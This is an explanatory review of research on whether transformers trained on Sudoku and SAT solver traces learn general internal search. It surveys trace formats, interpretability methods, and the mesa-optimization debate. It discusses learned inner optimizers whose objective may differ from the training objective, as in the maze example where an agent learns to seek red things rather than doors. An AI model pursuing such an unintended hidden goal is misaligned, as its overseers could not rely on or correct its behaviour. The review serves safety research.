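# What networks trained on Sudoku and SAT solver traces show about learned internal search

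## Puzzle solvers, their traces and the question of inner search

Since 2024, several research groups have trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, on text records of the steps a program takes to solve a puzzle. The puzzles are Sudoku grids and Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, which ask whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The trained networks solve most new puzzles that resemble the training ones. It is less clear whether they do this with a search procedure that works on any puzzle of the type or with many separate rules that each work for only one pattern.

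The question matters to AI safety researchers because some of them think a network trained only to predict could end up running its own search, aimed at an objective nobody chose. This is hard to check in a large language model. Puzzles make the test more manageable because anyone can verify a solution and the experimenter knows exactly which steps the training text contained.

### Sudoku

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells in nine rows and nine columns, divided into nine three-by-three boxes. Every row, column and box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The puzzle supplies some of the digits as clues, and a proper puzzle has only one solution.

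Most solving methods start from the digits still possible for an empty cell, its candidate set. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, define it for the cell in row r and column c as

cand(r, c) = {1, …, 9} \ (digits in row r ∪ digits in column c ∪ digits in the cell's box)

where the backslash means "except". Suppose the row already holds 1, 4 and 6, the column 2, 4 and 9, and the box 3, 5 and 6. That leaves 7 and 8. If an 8 now goes in elsewhere in the column, 7 is the only candidate left and the cell is a naked single. There is also the hidden single: a digit that has only one possible cell left in some row, column or box, even if that cell has other candidates too.

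*Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (Norvig, 2006) builds a short solver on these two rules, and Kniazev and Fijalkow later used a version of it to produce training traces. Placing a digit shrinks the candidate sets of other cells, which can expose new singles, and the process repeats. This process, called constraint propagation, solves an easy puzzle by itself. On one of Norvig's hard examples, it stalled with 61 cells open and about 4.6 × 10³⁸ combinations of the remaining candidates.

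At that point the solver guesses. It picks an open cell with the fewest candidates, because a guess between two digits is wrong half the time, while a guess among seven is wrong six times out of seven. It tries a digit and propagates again. If some cell ends up with no candidates, the guess was wrong, so the solver backtracks: it undoes the guess and tries the next digit. The solver had to try only 25 possibilities on the hard example, because each guess leads to deductions that rule out many others.

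Norvig considered coding the dozens of named strategies that Sudoku enthusiasts use for particular patterns. In "naked twins", for example, two cells in a row have the same two candidates, so no other cell in that row can take either digit. Coding them all would have taken hundreds of lines, and he could never be sure that they covered every puzzle. His search routine took fewer than a dozen lines. Anyone can read an ordinary program's source code to see whether it uses search or coded strategies, but finding this out for a trained network, which consists of tens of millions of numbers, is a research problem.

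### SAT and DPLL

A SAT problem has variables that can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a formula is a set of clauses that must all hold. The task is to find values that satisfy every clause or show that none exist.

The basic deduction is unit propagation. When all but one literal of a clause are false, the last must be true. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a process of reduction, in which the solver drops each clause that already holds and deletes false literals from the others. If a clause has one literal left, that literal must be true, and if it has none left, there is a contradiction. DPLL, a procedure from the early 1960s named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, combines propagation with search. It guesses a variable's value when propagation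 stalls and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

Take four clauses:

- not-a or b
- not-a or not-b
- a or c
- not-c or d

No clause has a single literal, so the solver can't deduce anything until it guesses. Suppose it guesses that a is true. The clause (not-a or b) then forces b to be true, which makes both literals of (not-a or not-b) false, a contradiction. The solver takes back its guess and sets a to false, which satisfies both clauses containing not-a. The clause (a or c) then forces c to be true, and (not-c or d) forces d to be true. Every clause is now satisfied, and b can take either value.

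Sudoku can be written as a SAT problem. Each pair of cell and digit gets its own variable, 729 in all, and each cell gets the clause "this cell is 1, or 2, or 3", and so on to 9. A naked single is then unit propagation on that clause, since eight literals are false and the ninth must be true. What works on one puzzle type can therefore be evidence about the other, though SAT is much more flexible because each formula has its own constraints, whereas Sudoku's rules are fixed.

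### From solver steps to training text

To make training data, researchers run a solver on many puzzles and record its steps in a solver trace. Each trace is a sequence of tokens, the units of text that a transformer reads and produces. Research groups write their traces in different ways, and some of the differences matter later in this report.

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, represent each filled cell with three tokens, for its row, column and digit. Their solver uses seven human strategies and never guesses, and they discarded the puzzles it could not finish, which left 1.9 million. Their traces therefore contain no wrong moves. They also omit some of the solver's steps, because only two of the seven strategies fill in a cell. The other five remove candidates, and the traces don't record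 those removals.

Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, kept wrong guesses in the traces. Each move is a single token, and the traces use only the rules for singles. When those rules yield no more moves, the trace contains a marker, the number of guesses currently open, and then a guess. A different marker indicates a dead end, and the trace then continues with another digit in the same cell. They compare the process to DPLL, and they used the same format for a variant of SAT in which each clause has three literals and exactly one must be true.

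Kniazev and Fijalkow also record guesses and failed branches, and their solver randomises the order of its steps wherever it has a choice. It writes down all available naked singles, then hidden singles, and guesses only when it has neither. The trace shows which cell the solver picked, but not the candidate sets or the scan for the cell with the fewest candidates. A network must compute these itself to continue the trace correctly.

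For SAT, Pan and colleagues write formulas in a standard notation where numbers stand for variables, a minus sign for "not", and a zero ends each clause. With a, b, c and d as 1 to 4, the formula above becomes

−1 2 0 −1 −2 0 1 3 0 −3 4 0

and its trace would assume 1, deduce 2, backtrack, set −1, deduce 3 and 4, and finish with the verdict "satisfiable".

Training then consists of predicting the next token. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

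L = − Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

where sₜ is the token at position t. Shah and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Kniazev and Fijalkow all sum only over the solver's steps and leave out the tokens that state the puzzle. Giannoulis and colleagues changed the loss slightly: where several next moves are equally valid, theirs adds up −log p over all of them. Predictive training of this sort is also imitation, because the sequences record what a solver did. Nothing in the loss rewards a solved puzzle as such.

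### One forward pass at a time

A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to one predicted token. The network turns each token into a vector (576 numbers in the Sudoku networks) and sends the vectors through a fixed stack of layers, eight in the Sudoku networks and six or twelve in those Pan and colleagues trained. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward step, or MLP, then transforms each vector separately. Each step adds its output to the vector it received. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

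In the simplest setup, the program running the network appends the highest-scoring token to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The tokens added this way form the written trace, which looks like a solver trace but comes from the network.

NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, which caps the number of consecutive steps behind any one prediction. A layer can do many things in parallel, such as checking all the clauses of a formula, but it cannot take its own result as input for another round. A longer chain of dependent steps has to go through the written trace. A network could therefore take part in a search without containing one, because each pass might only work out the next line while the guesses and backtracking happen in the trace. Internal search means, more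 narrowly, that the network considers and compares alternatives within its activations, the numbers passed between its layers.

### Same answer, different mechanism

Suppose a network has learned to conclude that x is false whenever a SAT formula contains two clauses of the form (not-x or y) and (not-x or not-y). This rule is sound because y cannot be both true and false. On the formula above, it yields "a is false" without a guess or a contradiction, and c and d follow as before. The answer alone does not distinguish this network from one that runs DPLL.

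Now replace the pair with three clauses:

- not-a or b
- not-b or e
- not-a or not-e

The variable a still has to be false. If a is true, then b is true, so e is true, and the clause (not-a or not-e) fails. Unit propagation finds this with one more step than before. (After backtracking and deriving c and d, the solver still has to satisfy (not-b or e), which it can do by setting b to false.) But no two clauses now match the pattern, so the shortcut doesn't apply. A rule for this three-clause pattern would handle this case but not a chain one link longer.

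A shortcut is a learned rule that gives the right step for a particular pattern and fails where the pattern is absent or misleading. A reusable search procedure is a single routine that finds solutions to many different problems. A test set cannot distinguish the two if every contradiction in it comes from a pair like the one above, no matter how many puzzles it contains.

The written trace may not help much either. A network could reach "a is false" by the shortcut and still write down the failed guess first, because the traces it learned from contain failed guesses. Giannoulis and colleagues note that imitating a solver's mistakes encourages the network to keep producing them.

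Researchers either vary the puzzles or look inside the network, where their three main tools are probes, ablation and patching. A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a fact can be read from the network's activations. The usual kind computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability. Ablation removes part of the network's activity, often by replacing it with its average over many puzzles, to see whether the output depends on that part. Patching replaces part of the activity with specific values, such as those from a run on a different puzzle, to see whether the output changes accordingly.

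Probes used alone are the weakest of these kinds of evidence. NicholasKees and janus give the example of probes that could predict "king safety" from the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program. Such a probe might have picked up the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety. Even if the network does represent king safety, that information may play no part in its choice of move. In the SAT example, a probe for "a is false" would succeed on both networks. A probe for the intermediate step, "b would have to be true if a were", would be more informative, particularly if patching that step changed the network's answer for a.

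### What counts as search

Whether any of this amounts to search depends on the definition, and people in this debate use at least three.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's algorithm, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the search. Planning programs qualify, and so does the training process, which searches over network weights for ones that lower the loss. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. They call a network it produces a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", if that network is also an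 optimizer.

An inner optimizer, also called a mesa-optimizer, is a trained network that itself searches for options scoring high on an objective it represents. The safety worry is that this objective may differ from the training objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach red things instead, and nobody would notice the difference until it was put in a maze with blue doors.

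Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, defines search more narrowly, as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best. He treats this as a matter of degree. The route-finding algorithm A* is a central example because it may evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems. A thermostat, which compares the temperature with a target and reacts, does not search at all, and neither does a method that calculates the best answer directly. He describes human problem-solving as "not very search-like" because people look at perhaps a few dozen options. By that standard, Norvig's solver, which tries 25 possibilities on a hard Sudoku, is a fairly mild case of search.

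*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) puts less emphasis on candidates. John Wentworth describes a general-purpose search process as one that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it. In his example, someone planning a trip to the shops starts from the tightest constraint, a free hour in the calendar, and fits the rest around it, rather than listing whole trips and comparing them. The important property is that the process is retargetable, meaning that it finds a different plan when given a different goal. Several commenters found this too broad. Vendrov objected that it would cover Gauss–Jordan elimination, a mechanical method for solving linear equations, and another reader thought it would include lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems.

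In the SAT example, the pair rule fails all three definitions. Full DPLL meets all three, though only just in Vendrov's case, because it tries out assignments and checks them against clauses that it holds explicitly. The definitions may disagree on unit propagation without guessing. It compares no alternatives, so Vendrov would exclude it, and Hubinger and colleagues probably would too. But it works on any formula that propagation alone can solve, so it arguably meets Wentworth's definition.

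The two puzzle types also differ under his definition. Sudoku has about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed grids, but the goal is always the same, so a network trained only on Sudoku never has to accept a different one. A SAT network receives a new set of conditions with each formula. Generality on SAT would therefore be better evidence of a retargetable search than generality on Sudoku.

Wentworth's point about constraints complicates the use of probes to look for search. NicholasKees and janus observe that a network could search over constraints or subproblems without ever representing a complete candidate solution. Failing to find half-finished Sudoku grids in the activations would therefore not rule out search.

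### From solved puzzles to inner optimizers

The three authors also disagree about whether training should be expected to produce search, with Hubinger and colleagues and Wentworth offering reasons for it and Vendrov reasons against. The puzzle experiments bear on that dispute only by way of a longer argument:

1. The network solves puzzles that were not in its training text.
2. So it searches internally.
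3. So the search is general, and not tied to the patterns of its training puzzles.
4. So the search serves a goal that the network represents.
5. So large models trained on prediction do the same.

There is solid evidence that trained networks can solve puzzles. Kniazev and Fijalkow's network, for example, completed 97.5% of 150,000 held-out grids. Separate evidence is needed to show that a network searches internally, that its search generalizes, or that the search serves a goal of the network's own. A network can also solve puzzles through shortcuts, or by searching in the written trace rather than internally. Even a real internal search might work only on formulas of the size it was trained on. And a routine that finds legal Sudoku digits may be just a part of predicting what a solver would write next, in which case it is unclear whose goal, if anyone's, it serves.

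These findings are hardest to extend to large language models. The Sudoku networks of Shah and colleagues and of Giannoulis and colleagues each have 42 million parameters and were trained only on puzzles. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters and was trained on ordinary text, in which people mostly write down their conclusions and leave out the dead ends.

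## Why predictive training might produce general search

The training loss depends only on how well a network predicts the next token, and very different algorithms can predict equally well. Scott Alexander makes this point about language models in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Anyone who expects training to produce a search routine therefore needs to explain why it would find search rather than another algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons, generalization and compression, and Wentworth added a third. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, which suggests that simple rules may not be enough.

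### Search as a way to generalize

Hubinger and colleagues measure in bits how much work it takes to find a good policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. Each bit halves the remaining options, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They argue that a given level of performance always requires some minimum number of bits, but that these can come from two places. Training can tune the right responses in advance, or it can produce a network that works out a response when it meets the situation.

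Suppose a task has N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of search in any situation costs f(x) of them. Training spreads the rest over all N kinds, so each situation gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. Say each bit of search costs ten bits of training. With five kinds of situation, moving ten bits from tuning to search takes two bits away from each situation and gives back one, so tuned responses win. With a thousand kinds, the same move takes away a hundredth of a bit and gives back one.

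Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but the best chess, Go and shogi programs of 2019 used a hand-written tree search, which explores possible moves and the replies to them. Hubinger and colleagues thought an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well.

They call the formula a toy model and admit in a footnote that N is vague. For Sudoku, the result depends heavily on how N is counted. If every grid counts as a separate kind of situation, N is astronomically large and the formula should strongly favor search. But the rule for naked singles is the same on every grid. If N counts only the patterns that need different deductions, it may be closer to the few dozen named strategies that Norvig decided not to code, and a network might manage with a separate rule for each.

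If the argument is right, a network trained on solver traces should produce correct steps even on puzzles with patterns that never came up in training. A network trained only on puzzles and their solutions should also solve such puzzles, but it has no trace in which to try out possibilities, so any search would have to be internal.

### Search as compression

The second argument has three premises:

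1. Some tasks require a complex policy.
2. Training tends to prefer simple policies to complicated ones.
3. A search routine is much simpler to describe than the policy it produces.

Training on such tasks should therefore tend towards search. Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as "a highly-compressed version of whatever policy it ends up implementing". In their example of a long maze, a list of every turn takes a lot of space, while a program that finds a path through any maze is fairly short. If the pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough, training on a single maze could produce a network that solves all mazes. Unlike the generalization argument, the compression argument can therefore work without a diverse task. The task still needs some structure to exploit, since a network trained to label random noise would have nothing to compress.

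Wentworth supports the second premise by arguing that training is more likely to find a policy that needs only a few of a network's parameters. The other parameters can take almost any value, so more settings of the weights implement that policy. Vendrov disputes this, and the next section covers his reasons.

The first premise is easy to accept for Sudoku. Norvig's dozen lines support the third by showing that search can be compact in source code, but whether it is also compact in a transformer's weights is an empirical question. So is the second premise.

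If the compression argument is right, a network trained on solver traces should learn the solver's procedure, including details such as guessing in the cell with the fewest candidates, because the shortest description of millions of traces is probably the program that generated them. A network trained on solutions alone could learn any method that works and fits in one forward pass, since a proper Sudoku has the same solution whichever solver finds it.

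### Evidence on diversity and simplicity

Experiments on in-context learning, where a network picks up a rule from examples in its input without any change to its weights, provide some evidence on the second premise. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the next ball in sequences that were each drawn from one of D urns. The network could memorize all D urns and work out which one it was seeing, or it could estimate the mix of balls from the draws so far, which also works for urns it has never seen.

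Networks trained on few urns behaved like the memorizer, and networks trained on many behaved like the general estimator. The same shift occurred in a linear regression task and a classification task. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In their model, the log odds of memorizing over generalizing are

γ t^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where t is the number of training steps and ΔL is the advantage in loss that memorizing has on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing methods, estimated from the size of their code and data after compression. More urns make K_M larger, which favours the general method. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions. With only these three fitted, it matched the networks closely, explaining 97% of the variance on the regression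 task.

This is good evidence for some preference for simplicity. But the first term grows as training continues, so at moderate diversity a network may generalize at first and memorize later. Wider networks also memorized more, which Wurgaft and colleagues model with a smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity. If that pattern continued up to the size of large language models, the compression argument would be weaker for them.

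Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer a rival explanation for the effect of diversity in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Above a threshold number of chains, the network abruptly learned a general method of finding earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and counting what came next. They attribute the threshold to which circuit forms first, with the general one forming before the memorizing one when there are many chains to memorize. Somewhat above the threshold, the network still memorizes the chains eventually if training lasts long enough. They propose a second, higher threshold beyond which the network can't store the chains reliably, so it keeps the general method.

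On this account, the network learns the general method because it forms sooner or because the network lacks the capacity for the alternative, and the method's shorter description may not matter. If search takes a long time to learn, this would make it less likely to develop, because the network could learn a collection of heuristics first, even a less compact one. Both experiments support the claim that varied training data favours general methods, but they don't test whether it favours search, because estimating frequencies from a sequence doesn't require comparing alternatives.

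### Conditions for inner optimization

Hubinger and colleagues list features of the task and of training that should make an inner optimizer more or less likely. The right-hand column below applies their list to the puzzle experiments.

| Feature | Expected effect | In training on solver traces |
|---|---|---|
| Varied, branching task | More likely | SAT constraints change with every formula, but Sudoku's rules never change |
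| Narrow task | Less likely | The networks see nothing but puzzles |
| Humans to model | More likely | No human behaviour to predict, though the solver itself searches |
| Gradual path to search | More likely | Rules for singles help before the network can handle guesses |
| Wide range of possible algorithms | More likely | The number of layers limits what one pass can compute |
| Bias towards short descriptions | More likely | Present to an unknown degree |
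| Limit on running time | Less likely | Each token gets one forward pass |
| Memory for intermediate results | More likely | The written trace serves as memory |
| Search built into the system | Less likely | The trace format already includes guesses and backtracking |

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the loss, so it can miss a very good algorithm if everything similar to that algorithm performs badly. This could happen with search, because a large part of the routine may have to be in place before it helps. Solver traces should make search easier to learn gradually, because each step the network predicts correctly lowers the loss.

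A search routine can be a short program that takes many steps to run, so a preference for short programs favors search, while a limit on steps pushes training towards working out good rules in advance. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of logic gates) for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. They call the conjecture speculative, but it is relevant here because a forward pass, with its fixed stack of layers and no loops, looks more like a circuit than an ordinary program.

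*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a forum version of the same argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, says that the more optimization a hand-written search does explicitly, the less the network has to do itself. The last row of the table extends this point to networks trained on solver traces. Nobody writes a search routine into the Sudoku networks, but they learn from the traces to write out guesses and dead ends. A network trained this way may have little need for internal search, even if it has learned a fully general procedure.

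Human modelling is the condition that connects most directly to language models. People often act as optimizers, so a network that predicts them well may have to reason about optimization, and it could then use the same mechanisms to optimize. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting a person's behaviour might require running something like human judgment, including internal motives. This could apply even if the task has nothing to do with people, as long as people produced the training data. Solver traces are a simpler case, because the solver that produced them is known to search.

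*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger later co-wrote, predicts that language models will develop the machinery for long-term optimization because they have to predict people who plan ahead, but that by default they will use it only to make predictions. Further training on rewards might then repurpose it. The paper also warns that a predictor could run internal searches to manage its own computation, and proposes using step-by-step text to get difficult work out of a model that can't run such a search in one pass. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, Hubinger puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment from predictive training alone at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. Hubinger, an early proponent of the inner-optimizer worry, now expects prediction to yield "a predictor, not an agent", though that predictor may still search.

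### One routine for many problems

Efficient search needs heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look first, and heuristics tend to be specialized. If every new problem needed its own set, a general search routine would save very little. Wentworth answers that there are general methods for generating heuristics. The best understood is relaxation, which means ignoring some of the problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the full one.

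Suppose a driver wants the shortest route from town S to town G. One road from S runs 4 km to town N, and another runs 2 km to town W. The problem is hard because the car must stay on the roads. If it could leave them, the best route from any town would be a straight line to G, which is 6 km long from N and 11 km long from W. No route by road can be shorter than the straight line, so a trip through N is at least 4 + 6 = 10 km and a trip through W is at least 2 + 11 = 13 km.

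The search therefore tries N first and finds a 7 km road from there to G, for a total of 11 km. It can stop without checking any roads beyond W, because no trip through W can be shorter than 13 km. If the road from N to G had been 12 km long, the total would have been 16 km and the search would have gone back to check W. The A* algorithm works this way. For a different destination, the routine stays the same and only the straight-line distances change.

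The fewest-candidates rule in Sudoku seems to come from the same method. Counting the digits that fit in one cell, while ignoring the other empty cells, solves a heavily relaxed version of the puzzle. The count shows where a guess is most likely to be right. Wentworth also observes that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. For a busy person, starting from the calendar works as well for planning a meeting or a trip to the cinema as for planning the trip to the shops.

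His other main point is that search is recursive. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program looks for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento. A routine that accepts any start and destination can handle all of these searches, and it takes less space than a separate routine for each route. Sudoku has the same structure, since a grid with one more digit filled in is another Sudoku. DPLL also applies the same procedure to what remains of a formula after each guess.

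One reader, Leon Lang, objected that solving the subproblems still involves trying options. Wentworth agreed that it can, but said that trial and error is fine once a subproblem is small enough, and that most of the work goes into making it that small. In Sudoku, trying two digits in one cell takes little computation, while trying every way to fill 61 cells is impractical.

Relaxation and recursion are known to work, but whether training finds them is an empirical question. Wentworth says this depends on a varied environment and an architecture that can express the routine. Transformers may not meet the second condition, because within one forward pass a routine that calls itself needs another copy of its machinery in a later layer. Even Vendrov found the relaxation argument strong, but he thought the recursion argument applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly.

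A network trained on solver traces gets around this limit by writing out the trace, because it runs the same weights again for every token. If the argument is right, the same internal components should carry out the search at the start of a puzzle and after three nested guesses, so ablating them should impair both. A network trained only on solutions would need similar components in several successive layers, each carrying the deductions a little further.

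### When predicting is harder than writing

Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A text might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer can pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97". A network predicting the text sees 8633 first and has to factor it to produce 89. If it divided by each prime in turn, starting from 2, it would need 24 tries.

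The same thing can happen whenever a text gives a result before its cause, or leaves the cause out. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of a medical report that stops just before a blood test result. The doctor only had to copy down the result, but a network has to predict it from the patient's symptoms, so a better grasp of medicine would lower its loss.

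The loss function implies that predicting some text takes more work than writing it did. Yudkowsky concluded that training on human text doesn't limit a network to human ability, and that such a network needn't think the way people do. Whether training finds a method for the hard predictions is an empirical question, and he granted that a language model would not learn to factor products of large primes. One critic replied that a network has limited resources and will use them where they reduce the loss most, so one can infer little about what it will learn from the difficulty of perfect prediction. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they don't know whether language models will learn enough to automate science.

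Like the prime list, solver output without the steps gives results but not the work that produced them. In the full trace for the four-clause SAT formula from the previous section, the solver assumes that a is true, deduces b, reaches a contradiction and backtracks. The network can predict each of these tokens with one round of checking the clauses. If the training text contains only the final assignment, the first token gives a as false, so the network has to find the contradiction before writing anything, by internal search or by a shortcut that happens to fit. For a hard Sudoku, the first missing digit may depend on a long chain of deductions and failed guesses. A network with limited resources might get the easy cells right and have a higher loss on the rest.

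Full traces remove most of this difficulty, but the traces of Shah and colleagues leave out the steps that eliminate candidates, so their network has to work out the effect of those steps internally. Kniazev and Fijalkow's solver poses a milder problem because it writes the available naked singles in random order. If there are k of them, the solver needs only one for its next move, but the network has to find all k to make the best possible prediction, which gives each a probability of 1/k. The network can check every cell in parallel without comparing alternatives, so this extra work isn't search in the narrow sense.

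## Why it might produce heuristics instead

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov argues against inner search on the grounds that a short program can take a very long time to run. The compression argument assumes that training favours networks with short descriptions, but a transformer has a fixed amount of computation for each token, and a search would use up much of it. Vendrov thinks training is more likely to use that computation for a good direct policy, which might be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

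Hubinger and colleagues allowed for this possibility in 2019. Developers usually spend far more computation on training a network than on running it, so it generally makes sense for training to do the optimizing and leave behind "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They thought Go, chess and shogi were already causing problems for this approach.

### Short programs and fast programs

Vendrov's example of a short program is bogosort, which shuffles a list, checks whether it is in order, and shuffles again if it isn't. It takes a line or two of code and counts as search in his sense because it generates candidates and tests them. Eight different numbers have 40,320 possible orders, so bogosort needs 40,320 shuffles on average to sort them.

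A sorting network does the same job with a fixed list of comparisons and doesn't generate any candidate orders. Each comparison looks at two positions and swaps the numbers there if they are in the wrong order. Eight numbers take 19 comparisons, many of which can run at the same time, so the job takes six rounds. The program is longer than bogosort because it lists 19 pairs of positions, and it only works on lists of eight.

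The usual measure of description length, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. It ignores running time, so it favours short but slow programs such as bogosort. Vendrov suggests that human programmers also favour short programs, because their own time costs more than the computer's, and that this makes search look more natural than it is. A transformer could fit six rounds of comparisons into its layers, but not 40,320 shuffles.

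He describes a typical network's budget as at most 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If testing one candidate took five serial steps, the network could test ten in a row. It could test more side by side, but each test would get a smaller share of the computation and memory, and none could use another's result.

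Search also loses some of its advantage as a short program. A network that repeats a search step six times in one forward pass needs six copies of that step, and training has to produce each one. Norvig's search code would be longer than a dozen lines if every repeated step had to be written out.

Vendrov limits his claim to search. He accepts that training might produce other kinds of goal-directed behaviour, such as a thermostat's.

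### How tight the budget is

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines search as a process in which intermediate results determine both the next step and when to stop. A single forward pass can't do this for an unlimited number of steps, though a network that writes a trace can. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) puts the limit for a single pass at roughly one step per layer.

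That ceiling is too low for some problems. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied depth-first search, which follows one path through a network of nodes until it reaches a dead end and then backtracks. They proved that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps when it chooses where to go next. That makes 33 steps for eight layers and 513 for twelve. The distance doubles with each extra layer because the network can combine what it has already worked out. If it knows which nodes are within four steps of every node, it can put two such stretches together to find everything within eight.

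This matters for SAT because a clause such as (not-a or b) works like an arrow from a to b. A chain of such clauses forms a path, so a twelve-layer network could in principle spot a contradiction hundreds of deductions away in one pass. Longer clauses are harder because, with three literals, a deduction can depend on two earlier deductions, and computer scientists suspect that no general method can speed up such deductions by doing them in parallel.

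The doubling method weakens Vendrov's step count more than his conclusion, because it computes all distances in parallel and never backtracks. In that respect it is closer to the sorting network than to bogosort. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer network can learn depth-first search from a carefully designed set of search traces. But "A Neural Affinity Framework" cites an experiment by Saparov and colleagues in which transformers trained on graph search instead learned to merge paths in parallel, a method that failed when the search had to go deeper.

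The budget still matters when a network writes out its trace, because the network has to work out each new step in one pass. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) notes that after a dead end, this includes finding the right place to return to. The paper assumes that more deeply nested guesses need more layers. Ma and Sojoudi proved that this isn't true of graph search, where two layers are enough for every step, including backtracking, if the network is wide enough for the number of nodes.

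### Which puzzles reward search

Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes with randomly placed walls. If no rule of thumb indicates which corridor leads out, a network loses little by searching instead of using heuristics, and a preference for simplicity could lead it to learn search.

Most Sudoku puzzles used for training need little or no search. Kniazev and Fijalkow took theirs from a set of three million that OpenML (2022) describes. Simple scanning solves 43% of the set. The others are rated by the average depth of an automated solver's search tree, and the highest rating is 8.5. A trace without wrong guesses takes a little over 80 tokens, and Kniazev and Fijalkow report that only 0.9% of their traces were longer than 250, so very long runs of failed guesses are rare. Shah and colleagues removed every puzzle that needed a guess, so a network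 trained on their data has no reason to learn search.

Even hard Sudokus have a lot of structure. Nearly all published ones can be solved with strong deduction rules plus a simple test that rules out a candidate if trying it by itself leads to a contradiction. These tests don't depend on each other, so a network could run many of them in parallel. By Vendrov's definition that would be a search, but a shallow one with no nested guesses.

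Random SAT is closer to the maze. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) uses randomly generated formulas because they avoid "domain-specific biases". With three literals per clause, the difficulty depends on the ratio of clauses to variables. Formulas with a low ratio have many solutions, and those with a high ratio quickly lead to contradictions. The hard formulas are near a ratio of 4.27, where about half can be satisfied. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) found in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition* that a good solver's median time on these grew by a factor of about 2.3 for every 25 variables added and reached ten hours at 600 variables.

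Yet they could predict whether such a formula was satisfiable with about 70% accuracy from features that are quick to compute. A decision tree with only two features did almost as well. One was the balance between positive and negative literals, and the other came from a relaxed version of the formula in which variables can take fractional values. Trained on formulas with 100 variables, the tree still scored above 65% on much larger ones. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, reports 84% at 600 variables for a deep network whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the formula.

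A SAT network that outputs only a verdict could therefore do well without searching. Producing a solver trace is harder because the trace must contain a satisfying assignment, which these statistics don't supply. Large formulas near the critical ratio probably fall under Vendrov's exception. Small ones may not require much search, since Xu and colleagues' solver finished those with 100 variables too quickly to time.

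Even on puzzles too irregular for heuristics, internal search should help only if the search is small enough to finish within a few layers. A single forward pass can't fit a search that takes a solver ten hours. A network that writes out a trace can search for longer, but each pass then only has to find the next step, and heuristics may be good enough for that.

### What Vendrov conceded

Wentworth replied in August 2022 that Vendrov was criticizing the wrong kind of search. He agreed that generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones is inefficient, but said relaxation and recursion were ways to avoid this.

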